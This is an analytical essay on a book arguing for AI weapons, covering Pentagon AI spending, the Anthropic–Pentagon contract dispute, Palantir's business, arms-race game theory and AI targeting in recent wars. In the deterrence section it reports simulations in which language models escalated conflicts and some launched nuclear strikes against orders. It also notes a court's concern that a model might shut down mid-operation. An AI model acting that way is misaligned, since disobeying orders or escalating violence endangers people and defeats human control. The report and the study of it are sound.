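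The Pentagon gave autonomy its own section in the budget for the first time in 2026 and asked for $13.4 billion, a little over 1 percent of a national defense request of about $1 trillion. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one because it covers whole drones and boats as well as software. Some of the increase therefore comes from relabeling, but hardly all of it.

AI's 0.2 percent share of the proposed defense budget is also weaker evidence than it seems, because software is cheap compared with ships. A single new aircraft carrier costs about seven times as much as the AI request for 2024. If drone swarms turn out as cheap as Karp and Zamiska expect, a military that bought them wisely would still spend most of its money on other things. The figure also measures the Pentagon's spending, not engineers' willingness to do defense work. If the Pentagon spent so little on AI,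 engineers had an ordinary commercial reason to work on something else.

### From refusing the work to arguing over its terms

By the time the book appeared on February 18, 2025, the refusals it describes were mostly over. Two weeks earlier, Google had removed the pledge against weapons from its AI principles. OpenAI had announced a partnership with Anduril, and Meta had opened its Llama models to American defense agencies. Hartung wrote during the 2024 election campaign that venture capital firms had already put tens of billions of dollars into defense startups. Karp and Zamiska considerably understate this support when they mention "pockets of support for defense work". Their claim that the vast majority of money and talent still went to consumer products may well have been true, but it would be true in almost any rich country at peace.

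In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that Palantir, Anduril and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz are all demanding looser rules for military purchasing, and sees signs that the government is receptive.

The Pentagon then came into conflict with Anthropic, one of its new suppliers. Anthropic had been willing to do defense work, and from November 2024 Palantir offered its Claude models to defense and intelligence agencies. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026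 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept, and it refused on February 26. In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a product from its systems. The department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California found that Claude posed no meaningful threat and that the designation was unlawful retaliation, Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. As Popular AI (2026) points out in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, the ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude but not to punish the company for its refusal. In September,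 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. The majority took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Hegseth criticizes Anthropic in language much like Karp's. The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI* quotes him accusing the company of placing "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The second accusation has some force, because voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but not a software company. But a buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere, and the Pentagon did. OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks as the talks with Anthropic collapsed.

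Anthropic doesn't fit the book's picture of the engineer who enjoys the army's protection but declines to help. It sold to the military and objected to two uses, one of them because it considers AI too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Karp can hardly call that concern frivolous, since in 2023 he asked for systems that keep the machine subordinate to its maker. Some tech workers do still oppose their companies' part in world conflicts, and Reis (2026) cites recent cases in *Design Concept*. But the book's complaint no longer describes the leading AI companies, which compete for Pentagon contracts. The current disagreement is over who sets the limits on what they sell, which Karp and Zamiska barely discuss.

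### The better rifle

One of the 22 points is that if a Marine asks for a better rifle, engineers should build it, and that the same goes for software. The idea comes from the book's chapter "Building a Better Rifle", in which soldiers ask for Palantir.

The Army had its own system for combining intelligence reports, the Distributed Common Ground System, which traditional contractors had built over many years for billions of dollars. Soldiers in Afghanistan found it slow and hard to use, and some units asked for Palantir's software instead, but headquarters often turned them down. When the Army planned the next version, it asked for bids to develop a new system from scratch, which shut out Palantir because it had a finished product to sell.

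Palantir sued the Army in 2016. A 1994 law requires agencies to consider commercial products before they commission new ones, and that October a judge of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Army had failed to do so properly. An appeals court agreed in 2018. The Army then ran a contest between Palantir and Raytheon, an established weapons maker, and in March 2019 chose Palantir for a contract potentially worth more than $800 million. Arnold Kling asked in his Econlib review how Palantir had got through the slow and political process of selling to large organizations, and the lawsuit is part of the answer.

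The lawsuit is better evidence for the book than the stories about protesters, because a disinterested judge found that the Army had wrongly excluded a software company. The ruling didn't establish that Palantir's product was better, since the judge only had to decide whether the Army had properly checked if a commercial product could meet its needs. The case also doesn't show a lack of belief, since Palantir's engineers wanted to sell the software to soldiers who wanted it, and the obstacle was the Army's bureaucracy.

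### What Palantir earns

Palantir no longer has much trouble selling to the government. Gerut (2026), in *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*, reports on its results for the third quarter of 2026, when revenue nearly doubled in a year, and gives its forecast of about $8.5 billion for the whole of 2026. The revenue came from these customers:

| Customers | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Growth over a year |
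|---|---|---|
| American companies | $984 million | 148% |
| American government | $953 million | 96% |
| Foreign governments | $192 million | 31% |
| Foreign companies | $184 million | 21% |

Governments together paid $1.146 billion, just under half of the total, according to *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Palantir said on the earnings call, transcribed in 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), that its American commercial business had overtaken its American government business for the first time. Its recent commercial customers include a clothing company and a home appliance maker. There is nothing wrong with these deals, but they show how strongly the market influences even a company whose executives argued against following it.

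Maven is now the foundation of Palantir's defense business. 金融界 reports that the project, which Google gave up, has more than 100,000 users across the armed services. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. The Army ordered eight of the company's TITAN systems, mobile ground stations that process targeting data, in the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier it had merged dozens of software contracts into one agreement that lets it spend up to $10 billion with Palantir over ten years. RealClearBooks' *Alex Karp Goes to War* (2025) names the CIA, ICE and, during the war in Gaza, the Israeli military among the company's other customers.

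Some of this work has divided Palantir's own staff. More than 200 employees signed a letter to Karp in 2019 about the company's ICE contracts, and in May 2025 thirteen former employees published an open letter accusing the company of abandoning its founding principles. A commenter on John Ganz's newsletter, Unpopular Front, who claims to have worked in marketing and design at Palantir, now thinks its jargon hid the company's real mission, but one unverified comment is weak evidence. The two letters matter more because their signers had already chosen defense work, so a distaste for the military cannot explain their objections.

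### Is the book a sales pitch?

In *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren’t Just Greedy*, Hartung predicts that Karp's approach would bring "billions of taxpayer dollars" to Palantir and companies like it. He quotes Karp telling investors in February 2025, the month the book came out, that whatever is good for America will be "very good for Palantir". Ganz, who panned the book for Bloomberg, extends the point beyond weapons. He writes at Unpopular Front that private firms like Palantir will take over the work of the civil service once the Trump administration's cuts have hollowed it out. Critics outside the left make the charge too. The Libertarian Institute's *Alex Karp, Charlatan* (2026) calls the book part "Pentagon funding proposal" and part plea to investors.

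Mother Jones (2026) suspects that Karp has an interest in influence as well as money, because if the engineering elite is to help articulate the national project, men like him get to decide what the country is.

Karp anticipated the charge in 2023, when he admitted Palantir's stake in the debate and wrote that its interests and the country's are "fundamentally aligned". He gave the example of Russia, where Palantir had never done business and so had nothing to withdraw after the invasion of Ukraine. The disclosure is to his credit, and the example does show a company choosing its customers by allegiance, but it doesn't show that the company's interests always match the country's. A supplier wants high prices and a customer who can't easily switch, and the taxpayer wants the opposite. Palantir and the Army fought each other in court for two years, and each presumably thought it was serving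 the national interest.

Palantir can still be right despite its financial interest. Whether China's army is building AI weapons doesn't depend on what Palantir earns from warning about them, and a company that has sold software to soldiers for years knows things that its critics don't. The motive matters for claims that readers have to take on trust, and they would want independent confirmation of those before acting on them.

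Much of the book is easy to verify independently. The history of military money in California is on the public record, and a court has confirmed the complaint about Army purchasing. Before relying on the account of Palantir's software predicting roadside bombs in Afghanistan, a reader would want casualty figures for units with and without the software, compiled by someone other than Palantir. Independent evidence is also needed for the Karp and Zamiska proposal that involves the most money, a new Manhattan Project for military AI, because its value depends on how such weapons perform in trials that their makers don't run.

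The sales-pitch charge also doesn't explain much of the book. Police software and the rearming of allies could bring Palantir business, but better pay for public officials, more forgiveness for politicians, a larger place for religion and a university course on the Western tradition wouldn't. The clearest example is the proposal for universal national service, which Quiroz-Gutierrez singled out in reporting on the 22 points. A conscripted army would need no software that a volunteer army doesn't already need, and a draft would take some of the young engineers Palantir hopes to hire.

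## AI weapons, deterrence and the race with China

Karp and Zamiska's case for a duty to build AI weapons depends on the claims that rivals will build them whatever America does and that superior American weapons will keep the peace. Either claim could be true without the other. If China builds AI weapons regardless but better American ones don't deter it, the United States would need its weapons to fight a war but couldn't count on them to prevent one.

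### Would rivals build them anyway?

A small example from game theory, with invented numbers, shows what the claim about rivals assumes. Two countries each decide whether to build AI weapons or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. A higher number is better for the country that gets it.

| What happens | Payoff to a country that wants an advantage | Payoff to a country that wants safety |
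|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It builds alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both build | 1 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

A country that wants an advantage does better by building AI weapons, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, building gives the country 4 points instead of 3, and if the rival builds, it gives 1 instead of 0. If both reason this way, they both build and get 1 point each, though they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Karp's "They will proceed" fits it well.

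A country that wants safety prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome. Suppose it values mutual restraint at 4, building while the other side holds back at 3, both sides building at 2, and holding back while the other side builds at 0. If it thinks the other side will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and building is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is therefore better when p is above 2/3. At 80 percent confidence, holding back is worth 3.2 and building 2.8, while at 50 percent, holding back is worth 2 and building 2.5.

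Inspections that raised such a country's confidence from 50 to 80 percent would therefore reverse its decision. Real countries also choose more than once, so even a country that wants an advantage may hold back if it expects its rival to detect cheating and respond. Whether rivals will proceed "whatever America does" depends on what they want and on whether each side can check the other.

The evidence about what China is doing mostly supports Karp and Zamiska. The Chinese government announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study from CSET, examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment and estimated that the army was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That is close to the $1.8 billion the Pentagon requested for 2024, though public contracts leave out secret work. In September 2025 China paraded uncrewed submarines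 and combat aircraft through Beijing.

In 2018 China told a United Nations meeting that it favored a narrow ban on fully autonomous weapons, which would cover their use but not their development. Its definition included only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, so a drone with an off switch would not have been banned.

Governments have since reached some agreement. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for more talks on autonomous weapons, with only Russia, North Korea and Belarus against. But neither the United States nor China joined the 35 countries that signed a statement of principles on military AI in Spain in February 2026.

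Checking compliance would be difficult too. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was banned by a treaty. No instrument does this for software. A drone that needs a person's permission to fire may differ only in its code from one that doesn't, and an update could change that code after an inspection.

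Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for a treaty limiting military AI. They instead discuss confidence-building measures, in which countries share information about their systems without accepting limits. They also want AI researchers to work on better ways to verify agreements.

For now, the American government can't assume that China will hold back on AI weapons. It could still try to find out whether China would do so under an agreement that both countries could verify. Karp shows little interest in this. In 2023 he wrote that the ability to use force is often the foundation of effective negotiation, but he didn't say what America should negotiate for.

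### What Schelling's theory requires

Karp takes his account of deterrence from Schelling, quoting his line, "To be coercive, violence has to be anticipated." Karp leaves out the next sentence in *Arms and Influence* (1966), where Schelling adds that the violence must also be avoidable by accommodation. A threat works when the other side expects harm if it attacks and expects to be left alone if it doesn't. Better weapons make the harm more believable, but they can also undermine the promise of safety, because a country facing a much stronger rival may expect an attack however it behaves.

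Schelling took that danger seriously. Fujimoto and Benz note that he also helped found the theory of arms control, which starts from the idea that enemies can both gain from limits.

Nuclear weapons meet his conditions unusually well, and AI software doesn't obviously meet them at all.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI weapons software |
|---|---|---|
| Visible effects | Two destroyed cities and many tests | Hard to judge until someone uses it |
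| Retaliation | Submarines can strike back after a surprise attack | Jamming or a cyberattack might disable it first |
| Copying | Needs rare materials and large plants | A thief can copy the files |
| Speed | Missiles take about half an hour between continents | Software can select a target in seconds |
| Reliability | Decades of tests | May fail in conditions it hasn't met |

Karp calls AI's capabilities "far less visible" than the atomic bomb's and treats this as a reason for haste. But low visibility weakens deterrence, because a country can't frighten rivals with an advantage they don't know about. It can reveal the advantage, but rivals then start copying it or working out how to defeat it. Copying is sometimes very easy. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military intelligence tool on Llama, a model that Meta gives away.

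Karp's argument that nuclear deterrence has weakened is a better case for AI weapons than the comparison with the atomic bomb. According to Fortune (2024), he told the *New York Times* in 2024 that deterrence has become less effective because the West is very unlikely to use a nuclear weapon, while its adversaries might. He wanted the Pentagon to develop autonomous weapons at full speed because he thought a simultaneous war with China, Russia and Iran was "very likely".

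He is right that a threat has to be believable. Nobody expects the United States to destroy a city over a small island, but a country planning an invasion might well expect thousands of cheap drones to sink its ships. Making an attack look likely to fail can prevent it as surely as threatening punishment.

This argument works best for drones that an enemy can count and has seen in action, held by a country that is plainly defending itself. It doesn't require American dominance in AI generally. The drawback is that a government more willing to use a weapon in defense may also be more willing to use it for other purposes.

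### The eighty years since 1945

The historical evidence for Karp and Zamiska's view is that great powers have not gone to war with each other since 1945. It is hard to know how much nuclear weapons contributed, because deterrence "succeeds when nothing happens", as the historians Lawrence Freedman and Jeffrey Michaels write (quoted by Fujimoto and Benz). American and Chinese soldiers also killed each other in large numbers in Korea from 1950 to 1953, when the United States had nuclear weapons and China did not.

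Even if nuclear weapons deserve much of the credit for the long peace, that peace is poor evidence for seeking superiority, because neither side was clearly superior for most of the period. Fujimoto and Benz recount that America's early lead over the Soviet Union had largely disappeared by the 1960s, and that policy came to rest on the belief that neither could win a nuclear war. Both kept trying to get ahead, with bigger weapons, more warheads on each missile and better defenses. This made the standoff less stable, and the two governments turned to treaties to limit these efforts. The last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, New START, expired in February 2026.

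Some of that peace was due to luck. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected off clouds had set off the satellites' sensors. Petrov had a few minutes to question the warning, which a commander facing weapons that react in seconds may not have.

Language models have also performed badly as commanders in simulations. In a 2024 experiment that Fujimoto and Benz describe, Rivera and colleagues had five models play national leaders, choosing among actions that ranged from trade deals to nuclear attack. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. In a 2025 study of twelve later models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders. Those models are now old, and simulations differ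 from real command decisions. Still, the Pentagon's plan to link its forces through AI-assisted networks includes the systems that command nuclear weapons.

Karp ends his 2023 essay with Einstein's letter to Roosevelt and doesn't mention that Einstein later regretted it. In 1947 Einstein told *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb. In 1954 he told the chemist Linus Pauling that signing the letter was the one great mistake of his life, but that fear of a German bomb gave some justification.

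Einstein's letter made sense in 1939 because he thought Germany might build a bomb. In 1942 the German army gave up on building one in time for the war. The Americans found strong evidence of this in late 1944 but carried on anyway. Einstein's regret doesn't prove he was wrong to write, since he couldn't have known what would happen. But it suggests that a country in an arms race should keep checking what its rival is doing and decide in advance what to do if the rival drops out.

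### What AI targeting has done in war

AI has made targeting faster. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an American officer using Maven could approve about 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. It also reported that soldiers identified tanks correctly 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. The software may have improved in the more than two years since, but the figures show that a system can speed up a war before it can identify targets as accurately as the soldiers using it.

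In Ukraine, AI has mainly helped drones get through jamming. A pilot who loses the radio link usually loses the drone, so Ukrainian companies added software that steers it over the last stretch without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that this raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10 to 20 percent to about 70 or 80 percent. Russia has fielded similar drones.

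In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published interviews with six intelligence officers about Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to score people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, though the army knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. By their account, commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a single junior fighter. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database.

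If the officers are right, a list of 37,000 names with a 10 percent error rate wrongly included about 3,700 people. A person approved each strike, so a human was formally in charge, but twenty seconds is too little time to exercise that control. The deaths also came from the limits that commanders set, which better software would not have changed.

The United States used AI in its 2026 war with Iran. *Silicon Valley Goes to War* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, refers to reports of AI-powered weapons systems in the strikes. Press reports also said that American forces had used Anthropic's Claude. In *Palantir CEO Alex Karp Highlights Faster, More Precise Warfare*, Kumaresan (2026) reports Karp's view that the ability to target "more precisely, quickly, and accurately" had changed how wars are fought. As Palantir's chief executive, Karp had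 an obvious interest in saying so. Semafor calls the American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab "devastating". Software did not necessarily choose the school, since people working from old information can also misidentify a target. Greater precision does not prevent that kind of error, because it only helps forces hit the place they intended to hit.

These wars are good evidence that AI helps armies find and hit targets, but much weaker evidence about deterrence. Russia invaded Ukraine before Ukraine had such drones, so the invasion doesn't show that they would have failed to prevent it, but Russia kept fighting for years after they appeared. In Iran, the side with the better software used it to attack. Iran fought back and put Palantir on a list of potential targets, Krasnova reports. Iran might have done more against a weaker America, but nobody can know that.

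Krasnova also reports that Karp believes America's adversaries can't replicate its battlefield superiority. Yet in July 2026 he warned the industry against underestimating how fast China was improving its AI models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Palantir CEO Slams OpenAI, Anthropic Over AI Token Economy*. Both views could be right if the American advantage lies in connecting models to sensors, weapons and experienced soldiers. In that case, having better models than China would matter less to deterrence than Karp's talk of a race implies.

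### A race in weapons and a race to general AI

That talk often concerns more than weapons. Karp told CNBC in 2025 that "either we win or China will win," according to OODA Loop's *Palantir CEO Karp says AI is dangerous*. UnHerd reports that he has also said Westerners "will have far fewer rights" if America doesn't lead. These statements could refer to military software or to general AI, meaning systems that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, including building better AI.

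The drone race and the race to general AI have different dangers. A country that falls behind in drones can buy more, and one that gets ahead gains at least some security. The leader in general AI might lose control of what it has built, which would be a disaster for the leader too. In the payoff example, this risk lowers the value of building alone, so a country that fears losing control should be more interested in mutual restraint, even if it dislikes its rival.

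Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks that governments and companies use the race mainly to escape regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he disputes three assumptions on which the case for dropping safety rules depends: that a lead lasts, that rules slow companies down, and that going faster makes the country safer. His best evidence is that American models' performance lead over Chinese ones shrank from nine percent at the start of 2024 to two percent thirteen months later, despite American controls on the export of advanced chips to China. That comparison covers general chatbots, not either army's targeting software. Speed may also still be valuable, because a lead of a few months might matter a great deal in a crisis or if AI began to improve itself quickly.

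Karp's recent statements partly fit Abiri's description. Moriarty (2026) reports in *Palantir CEO warns US against Europe's AI regulation path* that Karp urged the Trump administration not to follow Europe, which he said had "regulated itself out of business". But the people now asking for restraint want to slow development of the most advanced models, and few of them want Europe's rules.

That request has come from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His main reason was that AI had begun to help build its successors faster. rahulxyz (2026) quotes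 the passage in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* and doubts that the companies mean it, since they kept releasing stronger models.

Karp's tone on an AI pause has changed since 2023, when he questioned the motives of people who wanted one. He now says he would strongly favor a complete pause if America had no adversaries. *Palantir CEO's Stark Warning* (gentic.news, 2026) reported the remark in March. *Palantir CEO称暂停AI如同让对手获胜* (新浪财经, 2026) reported it again in September, along with his view that calling for a pause amounts to letting the adversary win.

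This is a large concession, because Karp no longer rests his case on the benefits of going ahead, only on what rivals would do if America stopped. A pause that China also accepted and America could verify would meet his objection. He may think such a pause is impossible, but then he needs an argument about verification, not just the observation that America has adversaries.

Max Hodak, who founded a brain-implant company, made that argument in November to Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who wants frontier training paused. According to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026), Hodak said that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". He may be right about a ban on all training. But a narrow limit on the biggest training runs might be easier to check than a limit on AI weapons, because the most advanced models still need large data centers, which are easier to find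 than the code inside a drone.

A pause can also be temporary and conditional. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a version in which one company stops, moves its staff to safety and product work, and resumes if others don't follow. He admits that this requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which they seldom do. Governments would have the same difficulty.

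Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, argues that the threat from China is a reason for AI companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Otherwise China could steal the most powerful system while it was still being developed, and the American companies would feel unable to slow down even if they saw the system going wrong. Karp's argument for haste doesn't consider that a lead isn't worth much if a rival can steal it.

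An American push for dominance in AI could also provoke an attack on American data centers. Hendrycks and two colleagues proposed in 2025 that states might deter one another from seeking sole control of advanced AI by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If China took that view, the pursuit of dominance that Karp advocates would give it a reason to strike American AI projects before they succeeded.

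Someone could therefore want the Pentagon to buy better drones and also want a slower race to general AI. Anthropic's leaders hold roughly these views, having supplied the military while calling for slower progress. The two goals aren't completely separate, because Claude, which American forces reportedly used against Iran, is a general model. But training a more powerful model as soon as possible isn't necessary for most of what Karp and Zamiska want for the armed forces, such as cheap drones, sound targeting software and faster purchasing.
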